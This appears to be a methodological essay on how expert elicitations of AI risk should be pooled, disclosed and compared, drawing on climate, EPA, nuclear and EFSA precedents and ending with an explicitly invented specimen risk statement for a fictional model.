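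If the regulator's limit is 1 in 1,000 per year, all four experts in Panel A think the developer exceeds it, while three of the four in Panel B think it does not. Keith wanted analysts to work through a decision separately for each expert, which outsiders can do only if they have each expert's distribution. The engineer Granger Morgan, in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, likewise prefers to show the range of judgements, because a combined distribution may not represent anyone's view. This is the case in Panel B, where no expert believes the pooled 75%.

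### What an outsider needs to see

The last row of the table shows why readers need to know who declined an invitation. SaferAI disclosed that only nine of the 43 experts it approached took part. Suppose the nine had put a risk at 10% on average and the other 34 would have said 2%. The average for all 43 would then be 3.7%. Readers can't make this correction themselves, but they can treat a low acceptance rate as a reason for caution. It also helps to know why experts refused, because one who thought the question unanswerable, unlike one who was too busy, has expressed a view that the pooled figure leaves out.

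The panel's mix of disciplines can matter just as much. The U.S. Climate Change Science Program's *Best Practice Approaches for Characterizing, Communicating, and Incorporating Scientific Uncertainty* (2009), which Morgan led, notes that a 1994 survey by the economist William Nordhaus found that natural and social scientists systematically disagreed over the damage from climate change. If one discipline's experts average 1% and another's average 10%, a panel with six of the first and two of the second averages 3.3%, while a panel with the numbers reversed averages 7.8%.

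Organisers should also disclose each expert's interests, such as employment, research funding, shares and past public positions. Readers who learned that every low estimate of an AI risk came from the developer's own staff would probably trust those estimates less, although the staff may know the system best.

Readers need to see the exact questions and the answer form. Experts who took part in *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks*, a study of two flame retardants, said that misunderstandings of the questions might have influenced their answers. They also objected that they could choose "very low confidence" but not "I don't know". Suppose five of ten experts put a risk at 1%, and the other five have no idea but write 50% because the form requires a number. The mean is 25.5%, and only readers who had seen the form would suspect why.

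The questions asked in an interview also affect the estimates. Morgan gives the example of a colleague who is asked for the longest time a drive to the airport could take and says 45 minutes. Asked whether it has ever taken longer, he remembers a 60-minute trip that made him miss a flight, and he raises his maximum to 65. According to the U.S. Climate Change Science Program, such challenges can be quite effective against overconfidence, while general training about it has little effect. A reported "maximum" may therefore mean different things in two studies if only one of them challenged its experts.

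Experts who read the same briefing may agree because of what was in it. If a briefing on an AI model describes only the attacks that the model failed to complete, a narrow range of low estimates is poor evidence that the risk is low. Organisers should publish the briefing and its date, because a newer model might complete those attacks by the time people read the report.

Suppose four experts first answer 1%, 2%, 5% and 40%, then 3%, 3%, 4% and 6% after a discussion. The mean falls from 12% to 4%. A report that gives only the second set suggests that the experts agreed all along. If it gives both sets, readers can ask why the fourth expert moved so far.

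The pooled estimate depends on the weights and the pooling rule as well as on the experts' answers. For the three experts at 0.1%, 1% and 30%, the linear pool is 10.4% with equal weights, but 2.0% if the expert at 30% gets a weight of 5% and the others share the rest equally. Organisers should state which rule and weights they used and whether they chose them before seeing the answers. Otherwise, they could try several combinations and publish the result they preferred.

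Finally, readers need the experts' reasons, including those of anyone who dissented. Morgan often brings a junior colleague who has recently reviewed the literature and can point out when an expert's answer conflicts with published work. Sometimes the expert had forgotten the work and changes the answer. More often, the expert knows about it but distrusts it, perhaps because of how the researchers calibrated their instruments. Readers can't tell from the number alone whether the expert rejected the conflicting evidence or never considered it.

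### What earlier studies published and withheld

In 1995, Morgan and Keith published interviews with 16 leading U.S. climate scientists. Their chart gave each scientist a row, with a box for the middle 50% of that scientist's distribution, tick marks for the 95% interval, a line for the full range, and dots for the mean and best estimate. All but one of the scientists largely agreed about climate sensitivity. The group disagreed much more about the temperature difference between the poles and the equator, including whether it would grow or shrink. A pooled estimate near zero could have looked like agreement that the difference would barely change.

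A later set of interviews suggests that a consensus range can be narrower than the ranges individual experts give. In 2005, Morgan and co-workers asked 24 experts how strongly airborne particles affect the planet's energy balance. To compare their answers with the IPCC's 2007 assessment, the U.S. Climate Change Science Program added the outer 90% bounds of the IPCC's two estimates, which overstates the IPCC's uncertainty. Even so, 13 of the 24 experts gave a 5th percentile below the combined lower bound, and seven gave a 95th percentile above the combined upper bound.

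The U.S. Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) commissioned a similar study of fine particulate matter, particles small enough to reach deep into the lungs. In 2006, its contractor, Industrial Economics, reported the judgements of 12 experts on how far cleaner air would reduce deaths. Ten put the probability that long-term exposure causes deaths at 90% or more, and the other two said 70% and 35%. If the ten averaged 95%, the panel's mean would be 88%, which would not show that one expert thought a causal link less likely than not. The EPA avoided this problem by calculating the benefits of a new air-quality standard separately for each expert.

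Nuclear SSHAC studies publish the most about how the assessors reached their judgements. The team behind a 2012 model of earthquake sources in the central and eastern United States published tables of the data it had considered, summaries of its workshops, and its reviewers' comments with replies. However, in a level 3 study like this one, the team agrees on one set of weights for the rival models, so readers don't see the weights each member would have chosen alone. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* (2024) covers elicitation more generally, and Coles, Baweja and Jefferson (2024) documented the lessons from applying it.

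A 1996 study of volcanic hazard at Yucca Mountain, a proposed nuclear waste site in Nevada, disclosed more about each expert's judgement. Its ten earth scientists each wrote an assessment, which the report printed under their name. The pooled mean frequency of a volcanic event disrupting the repository was about 1 in 67 million per year, with a 90% interval of 1 in 1.9 billion to 1 in 20 million. Readers could see how each scientist had contributed to that range.

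The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) publishes much less about individual experts. According to *Review of SEE guidelines*, a survey of guidance on structured expert elicitation, EFSA's guideline covers Cooke's method, SHELF and EFSA's own version of Delphi. EFSA's plant-health experts use elicitation to estimate, for example, how many of 10,000 imported plants will be free of a pest. Their reports give an agreed distribution from the 1st to the 99th percentile, with separate reasons for the low, central and high values and for how precise the experts think the estimate is. Readers can follow the reasoning but can't see whether one expert's initial estimate was far from the others'.

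| Precedent | What it published | What it withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Morgan and Keith's climate interviews | Names, and every expert's distribution under a number | Which number belonged to whom |
| EPA particulate-matter study | Names, every expert's distribution under a letter, and reasons | Which letter belonged to whom |
| SSHAC level 3 earthquake study | Names, data, reasons, the team's weights and reviewers' comments | Each evaluator's separate weights |
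| Yucca Mountain volcanic study | Names, with each expert's distribution and reasons | Little about the final judgements |
| EFSA plant-health assessments | Names, the agreed distribution and reasons | Individual distributions |

AI assessors should show every expert's distribution, as the climate and EPA studies did, and give separate reasons for the low and high ends, as EFSA does. Neither takes much extra work, because the organisers already have the distributions and usually ask for the reasons. When a risk spans several orders of magnitude, the chart should use a logarithmic scale and separately label any probability an expert assigns to a value of zero.

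### Named or coded answers

The Climate Change Science Program reports that organisers usually tell experts their names will be public but not linked to particular answers. This is meant to reduce peer pressure, especially when an organiser asks for extreme values. An AI researcher might privately give a catastrophe a 20% chance but say 5% if an employer would see the answer, and another might exaggerate a risk to please colleagues who worry about it.

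Experts remain somewhat accountable when their answers are coded. The Program notes that they know their peers may ask them to defend even nominally anonymous answers. It also reports that, with very few exceptions, experts try to give their best judgement. But these observations come from the experience of people who run elicitations, not from an experiment comparing named with coded answers, and those people concede that funding, politics or earlier public statements could still influence an expert.

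The case for names is that readers can check an answer against the expert's interests and track record. In the Yucca Mountain study, anyone could compare a scientist's assessment with that scientist's published work. Names also make it harder for an organiser to misreport an answer, because the expert can object in public. (An expert can do this with coded answers too, but only by giving up anonymity.)

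For AI risk, coded answers are probably better, because many of the best-informed people work for the companies under assessment. Each expert should keep the same code throughout the report, so that readers can see whether one person accounts for all the high estimates. The organisers can add a broad description to each code, such as "works for a developer", if it fits several panel members. An independent body could hold the list that links codes to names, check it for conflicts of interest and score the experts' forecasts as outcomes become known.

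Replacing names with codes gives experts little anonymity on a small panel. If only one of nine experts is known for dismissing a risk, readers will guess who gave the lowest estimate. Organisers should warn experts about this before they answer, and should not promise complete anonymity.

### Hazardous scenarios

Full disclosure can be dangerous when a risk model describes how to carry out an attack. Participants in the 2026 workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe favoured tiered disclosure, in which the public sees the broad findings and only trusted technical bodies see the detailed scenarios, parameters or structure. They compared this with the practice of security researchers, who try to publish enough about a software flaw for defenders to prepare, but not so much that it helps attackers.

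Nobody can check an elicitation without the model's parameter values, because those values are the experts' answers. Some participants thought a model's structure would often be more useful to share, since parameter values may be more sensitive and less applicable elsewhere. That may be true for someone building another model, but the structure can also be more dangerous to publish. A list of the steps in making a pathogen could help an attacker, while "step 3: 5th percentile 2%, median 10%, 95th percentile 40%" reveals very little if the report doesn't describe step 3.

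Most of what an outsider needs is not hazardous at all, so a developer could divide the material like this:

| Who sees it | What they see |
|---|---|
| Everyone | The outcome in general terms, the panel and its interests, the method and weights, each expert's coded distribution for the total risk, and a list of what the developer withheld and why |
| Independent reviewers with clearance | The exact questions, the briefing, both rounds of answers for every step, and the reasons |
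| Government bodies that must respond | Also the specific targets, materials and unrepaired weaknesses |

The developer should not be the only judge of what is hazardous, because it could call an embarrassing estimate hazardous. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a four-level disclosure ladder and a formal procedure for deciding disputes about hazardous information. Workshop participants warned against letting one organisation both provide services to a developer and audit it. Reviewers could publish a short statement of whether they found the estimate sound and whether they saw everything they asked for.

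Independent checks of this kind appear to be rare. Navaie examined ten papers on AI alignment, the study of how to keep AI systems' goals compatible with human values. Nine discussed their uncertainty or limitations, but only one met the standard for transparency, and none cited an independent check of its main claim. The sample was small and Navaie rated the papers alone, but the results suggest that researchers find it easier to admit limitations than to get their work checked independently.

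Developers also have a legal reason to stay silent, because reporting a dangerous scenario before they have a fix may create evidence for a lawsuit. The workshop therefore discussed "safe harbour" rules that would protect people who disclose a risk in good faith. Such rules should not protect a company that misreports its experts' answers.

A developer that keeps the details secret can still prove later that it has not altered them. It can publish a cryptographic hash of the file, a short code that would almost certainly change if anyone edited the file. When the danger has passed and the developer releases the file, outsiders can recompute the code and check that it matches the published one.

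### When language models supply the estimates

Outsiders can check simulated experts more thoroughly than human ones, because they can run the same model again. To do that, they need the exact model version, the date, the settings, the full prompts and any documents or search tools the model used. A name like "Claude" or "GPT" is not enough, since developers regularly update the models they sell under one name. Developers also retire old versions, so the organisers should save every answer in full.

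Murray and colleagues included the personas of their simulated experts and an account of their reasoning in appendices, and said the code and prompts would follow. Readers need the prompts to find mistakes like the one Lorenz and Fritz traced, in which simulated panels misread a question about ransom payments. If a human reviewer corrected any of the model's answers, the report should also give the original values.

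Readers also need to know how many times the organisers ran the model, including runs they discarded. Suppose the answers to one question follow a lognormal distribution and typically differ from the median by a factor of about 3 (a standard deviation of 0.5 on a base-10 logarithmic scale). The geometric mean of 20 runs would typically be within a factor of 1.3 of the median. But an organisation that ran the model 20 times and published only the lowest answer would typically report a risk nearly nine times lower than the median.

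Running a model more times can't correct an error it makes every time, so a report should not pool a thousand answers from one model as if they came from a thousand experts. Jackson and colleagues consider comparing different models a higher research priority than comparing prompts. A report that uses several models should show each one's distribution separately, as it would for human experts.

Validation is the hardest item to supply. The organisers should report how the same model, with the same prompts, performed on similar questions with known answers, including how often its 90% intervals contained the truth. Those answers should have become public only after the model's training data ended, and the model should have no way to look them up. Otherwise, the model may score well only because it had seen the answers. The organisers should report any agreement with a human panel separately.

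## Comparing published AI risk estimates

Published figures for catastrophic AI risk range from less than 0.1% to more than 20%. Some of that range reflects real disagreement, but much of it comes from differences in the questions researchers asked and how they summarised the answers.

SaferAI's nine cyber risk models, published in December 2025, estimate the average annual loss from attacks that range from amateur phishing to state espionage. Saeri's Delphi study of June 2026 gives the probability that each of 24 AI risks causes a catastrophe within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. The oldest of the four, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. The research group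 AI Impacts repeated that survey in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025.

| | SaferAI's cyber models | Delphi study | Forecasting panel | Survey of AI researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Financial loss from one type of cyberattack | More than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable social harm | AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years | Human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment |
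| Period | An average year | Late 2025 to late 2030 | By 2030, 2050 or 2100 | No deadline in the main version |
| Conditions | Attackers have full access to AI of a stated ability | No new measures against AI risks | Slow or rapid AI progress up to 2030 | None |
| Central figure | Mean | Mean | Median | Median |
| Interval | Middle 50% of simulated losses | 95% interval for the panel's mean | None | None with the headline figure |
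| Combination | Equal-weight linear pool | Equal-weight linear pool | Median of the answers | Median of the answers |
| Main omission | New defences and unprecedented kinds of attack | The chance that at least one of the 24 catastrophes happens | Disempowerment without mass deaths | When it would happen |
| Disclosure | Acceptance rate, experts' reasons, one full baseline model | All data, without names | Questions and a summary of forecasters' reasons | Question versions and response rate |

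### Matching the events

The Delphi experts gave a mean probability of 21.5% that "dangerous capabilities", such as deception or weapons design, would cause a catastrophe by late 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 1% if AI progress is rapid and 0.08% if it is slow. The Delphi figure is about 20 times the Institute's rapid-progress figure and 270 times its slow-progress figure.

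Different definitions could explain most of this gap. Ten percent of humanity is more than 800 million people, while the Delphi study's threshold for catastrophe is a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion. The financial threshold is much lower than the death threshold. U.S. agencies typically value preventing one death at more than $10 million, so by that measure a million deaths are at least 100 times as bad as a $100 billion loss.

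The Institute also asked about a smaller event, in which AI kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62% probability by the end of 2050 and, if it happens, a one-in-four chance that it happens by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about 16% by 2031, though the product of two medians is only a rough guide to what the median expert would have said. This is not far below the Delphi study's 21.5%, but the Delphi experts still look more pessimistic because 50 deaths is an easier threshold to reach than a million.

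Adding the probabilities of the Delphi study's 24 risks does not give the total probability of a catastrophe. The experts gave 18 of the risks a probability of at least 10%. If those 18 were independent and each had a probability of exactly 10%, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. If the same few scenarios would cause all of them, the total could be little more than 21.5%, the highest estimate for a single risk. Saeri warns that the study did not assess this joint probability and that the catastrophes are probably correlated.

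The forecasting panel's figures are also hard to use, because each assumes a particular scenario. In the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030, and in the slow scenario it is only a capable assistant. Calculating an overall probability would require the probability of each scenario, including any in between.

The 23% figure for the rapid scenario in the Institute's 2025 report is unsuitable for this comparison because it is a forecast of the panel's opinion, not a probability of rapid progress. The average expert expected 23% of the panel to say in 2030 that the rapid scenario had come closest to events. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the Institute first presented this as a probability and reworded it after critics objected. An expert who is certain that 23% of a divided panel will choose "rapid" gives the same answer as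 one who sees a 23% chance that the whole panel will choose it, but only the second thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress.

The main version of the question in the survey of AI researchers has no deadline, so a reader can't convert its 5% into a probability by 2030 or 2100. But as AI Impacts' *FAQ* points out, someone who gives a 5% chance within 100 years must give at least 5% for all time. Another version of the question had that 100-year limit, and the median for each version was 5% or 10%.

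The Forecasting Research Institute has asked a short, exact question elsewhere. In *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, it asked 46 experts and 22 forecasters to estimate the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028.

### Means, medians and divided panels

People usually quote the researchers' median answer, 5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) also gives the mean, which was 16.2% among the 1,321 people who answered the main version. Journalists sometimes confuse the two, as when IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* called the 5% a mean. For an equal-weight linear pool, which averages the answers, calculating expected harm from the 5% would give less than a third of the correct figure.

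The choice matters even more when a panel splits into two camps. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an earlier project in which 22 people who disagreed about AI debated the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group put it at 20% and the sceptics at 0.12%, and neither moved much towards the other. If each group gets half the weight, a linear pool gives 10% and a logarithmic pool gives 1.7%. A median for the whole panel would depend mainly on which group had more members.

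The sceptics were mainly superforecasters, and the concerned participants were all domain experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, so track records don't settle which group to believe. Those questions came from a 2022 tournament that, according to Hadshar, brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The tournament's forecasts of AI risk are now mainly of historical interest, since the Institute's 2026 survey is much more recent.

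### Three kinds of spread

A range printed beside a group's estimate can describe any of these:

- **Spread between experts:** how much their answers differ. It doesn't shrink as more experts join.
- **Sampling error:** how much the group's mean or median would change if the organisers recruited another group of the same size from the same population. Four times as many experts would roughly halve it.
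- **Each expert's own uncertainty:** how unsure a single expert is about the quantity. Only better evidence should reduce it.

The Delphi study's interval for dangerous capabilities, 16.9% to 26.4%, describes sampling error. Saeri calculated it by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing new panels at random from the existing answers and recalculating the mean. The main text calls these intervals "confidence" intervals, but the supplement calls them "credible". A reader who believed the supplement could think the experts had narrowed the risk to within five percentage points.

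The width of the interval shows that the experts disagreed widely. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors on each side of the mean, so the standard error is 2.4 percentage points. Multiplying that by the square root of 120, the number of experts who rated this risk, gives a standard deviation of about 27 points among their answers. If the answers follow a beta distribution, the median is only about 9%, and the middle 90% of answers run from almost zero to about 80%.

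The survey of AI researchers has even less sampling error and a similarly wide spread. With 1,321 answers, the 95% confidence interval for the median runs from about the 47th to the 53rd percentile of the answers. AI Impacts reports that even the 45th percentile was 5%, so the interval's lower end is also 5%. But a lognormal distribution with the survey's median of 5% and mean of 16.2% has 90% of its values between 0.4% and 62%. The fit is rough, since it implies that 33% of researchers answered above 10%, while the actual share was at least 41%, depending on the version of the question.

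Sampling error also does not measure the effect of who chose to answer. About 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took part, as did 20% of the experts whose invitations the Delphi organisers could track. AI Impacts has good evidence that worried researchers did not produce its result, because those who had given the subject little thought also had a median of 5%. By contrast, a self-selected audience at a public Harvard University event gave a median in the 40–60% range. The event's organisers had changed the question's wording slightly and offered ranges to choose from, which may also have affected the answers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that alternative wordings can change survey answers substantially.

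Neither the Delphi study nor the researchers' survey reports how uncertain each expert was about their own probability estimates. The Delphi experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. This shows how unsure each expert was about the outcome, but it still gives only one number per expert for the probability of catastrophe.

In November 2026, researchers put the 2023 survey's question to 241 language models and had each give a probability with a 90% interval (*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, 2026). It is unclear what such an interval means for the probability of a one-off event. The models came from only 33 developers, so a sampling error calculated as if the models' answers were independent would be far too small.

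### Why SaferAI's mean lies above its range

SaferAI did ask its experts for their own uncertainty. In its chart for the ransomware model, each bar shows the mean annual loss with AI as a multiple of the mean loss without it, and a thinner error bar marks the interquartile range of the simulated losses with AI. For the human panel, the mean is above this entire range, which looks like a mistake.

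On each pass, SaferAI's single-loop simulation picks one of the nine experts at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions and multiplies the values. Because every expert is equally likely to be picked, the passes form an equal-weight linear pool. Each pass produces the loss in an average year, so the spread of results reflects the experts' uncertainty and their disagreements, but not random variation from year to year.

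Ordinary skew can raise the mean above the interquartile range. For a lognormal distribution, this happens when the error factor exceeds about 9. Multiplying three independent factors, each with an error factor of 3.6, gives a product with an error factor of about 9.

A few high estimates could have the same effect. Two of nine experts make up 22% of the pool, so their entire distributions can lie above its 75th percentile. If seven experts put the annual loss close to $1 billion and two put it close to $20 billion, the mean is about $5.2 billion, but both ends of the interquartile range stay close to $1 billion. Readers would need each expert's total to tell whether skew or disagreement raised SaferAI's mean. Murray and colleagues say the human panel's distribution has a heavier tail than the simulated experts', which is consistent with either explanation.

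Even this high mean may be too low. Murray and colleagues warn that damage per attack probably has a fat tail, in which rare, catastrophic attacks account for much of the expected harm. Their experts gave ranges around an average, and people find it hard to allow for extreme events when they do that. The method also fits a distribution with a fixed maximum to each quantity, called a PERT distribution. Its mean is:

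mean = (minimum + 4 × most likely value + maximum)/6

Suppose the fitted distribution for damage per attack runs from $100,000 to $5 million, with a most likely value of $500,000. The mean is $1.2 million. If one attack in 1,000 causes $1 billion in damage, that adds $1 million to the mean and nearly doubles it. The simulation can never draw such an attack because the distribution stops at $5 million. Murray and colleagues suggest modelling these extreme losses separately. They add that decision makers may prefer to see the probability that harm exceeds a stated amount rather than an expected loss.

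The width of the ranges also affects SaferAI's comparisons between AI and no AI. In seven of the nine models, the AI available in 2025 raised the expected loss. In the other two, ransomware against large companies and state espionage, it lowered it. This was partly because the simulated experts believed AI tools would hinder the attackers, and partly because they gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, which lowers a mean even if the typical value stays the same. Comparing medians as well as means would have made the effect of the ranges easier to spot. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

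### Restating the estimates

The table restates each estimate in the nuclear format as far as possible. It includes another question from the forecasting panel, on cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, because experts gave more than one percentile for it.

| Estimate | Mean | Median | 90% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware losses with AI, SaferAI's human panel | Published as a multiple of the loss without AI | Needs the simulation's output | Needs the simulation's output |
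| Catastrophe from dangerous capabilities by late 2030, Delphi study | 21.5% | About 9% if the answers follow a beta distribution | Impossible |
| AI catastrophe by 2030 with rapid progress, forecasting panel | Needs the individual answers | 1% | Impossible |
| Cybercrime losses reported for 2031 with rapid progress, forecasting panel | $77 billion if lognormal | $70 billion | $35 billion to $140 billion if lognormal |
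| Extinction or disempowerment, survey of AI researchers | 16.2% | 5% | Impossible |

"Impossible" means that the experts never gave the information, so no calculation can recover it. The organisers could still publish the 5th and 95th percentiles of the experts' answers, but should label them as a spread between experts. Readers can already calculate those percentiles and the exact median for the Delphi study, because its data are public.

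The cybercrime row can include an error factor because the Institute published both a median of $70 billion and a one-in-four chance of at least $93 billion. Fitting a lognormal distribution to these two percentiles gives an error factor of 2. The result depends on that choice of distribution and on whose belief the $93 billion represents. If it is the median of the experts' 75th percentiles, the interval describes a typical expert. An interval based on pooling all the experts' distributions would probably be wider, because it would include their disagreements.

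The same method is risky for SaferAI's ransomware model. The published mean lies above the interquartile range, which is possible for a lognormal distribution only if the upper end of that range is more than 6.2 times the lower end. If the ratio is smaller, the distribution isn't lognormal, and a 90% interval calculated by fitting a lognormal to the two ends of the range would be wrong. SaferAI could avoid the problem by reading the median and the 5th and 95th percentiles directly from its simulated losses. It has already plotted the full distributions for all nine models, so readers can estimate these values by eye.

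Even if these conversions gave every row a mean, a median and a 90% interval, the rows would not be comparable because they describe different events. A reader can convert a mean into a median by assuming a distribution, but that assumption can't convert an estimate for a $100 billion loss into one for 800 million deaths.

### A specimen statement

The following statement is invented, as are the developer, its model and its experts. Ten experts each gave a lognormal distribution, with an error factor of 5, for how often criminals would use "Model X" in a very damaging cyberattack. The median was once in 10,000 years for three experts, once in 2,000 years for four, and once in 400 years for three.

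| Item | Invented statement |
|---|---|
| Event and period | During 2028, criminals use Model X for most of the work in at least one cyberattack that causes more than $1 billion in damage worldwide. |
| Conditions | We release Model X on 1 January 2028 with its present safeguards, and potential victims do not improve their defences. |
| Our probability | 1 in 390. This combines the experts' mean with a 2% chance that our tests missed a capability that would raise the probability to 1 in 20. |
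| Experts' annual frequency | Mean 1 in 630; median 1 in 2,000; 90% credible interval 1 in 26,000 to 1 in 150. |
| What the interval covers | Each expert's own uncertainty about the frequency, and the differences between experts. It does not cover the missed capability. |
| Tail | The experts' pooled distribution gives a 0.5% chance that the frequency exceeds 1 in 50 per year. |
| Spread between experts | Their individual means run from 1 in 6,200 to 1 in 250. |
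| Sampling error | The standard error of the panel's mean is about a third of the mean. |
| Combination | Equal-weight linear pool, which we chose before seeing the answers. A logarithmic pool would have a mean of 1 in 1,240. |
| Panel | We invited 31 experts and ten accepted. Four of the ten work for us. |
| Omissions | Attacks that an AI system starts by itself. We have not estimated these, so our probability is probably too low. |
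| Evidence | Low confidence (limited evidence, low agreement). No attack of this kind has happened, and the experts' medians differ by a factor of 25. |
| Disclosure | We have published the questions, both rounds of answers and each expert's distribution under a code. We withheld the detailed attack steps, which independent reviewers have seen. |
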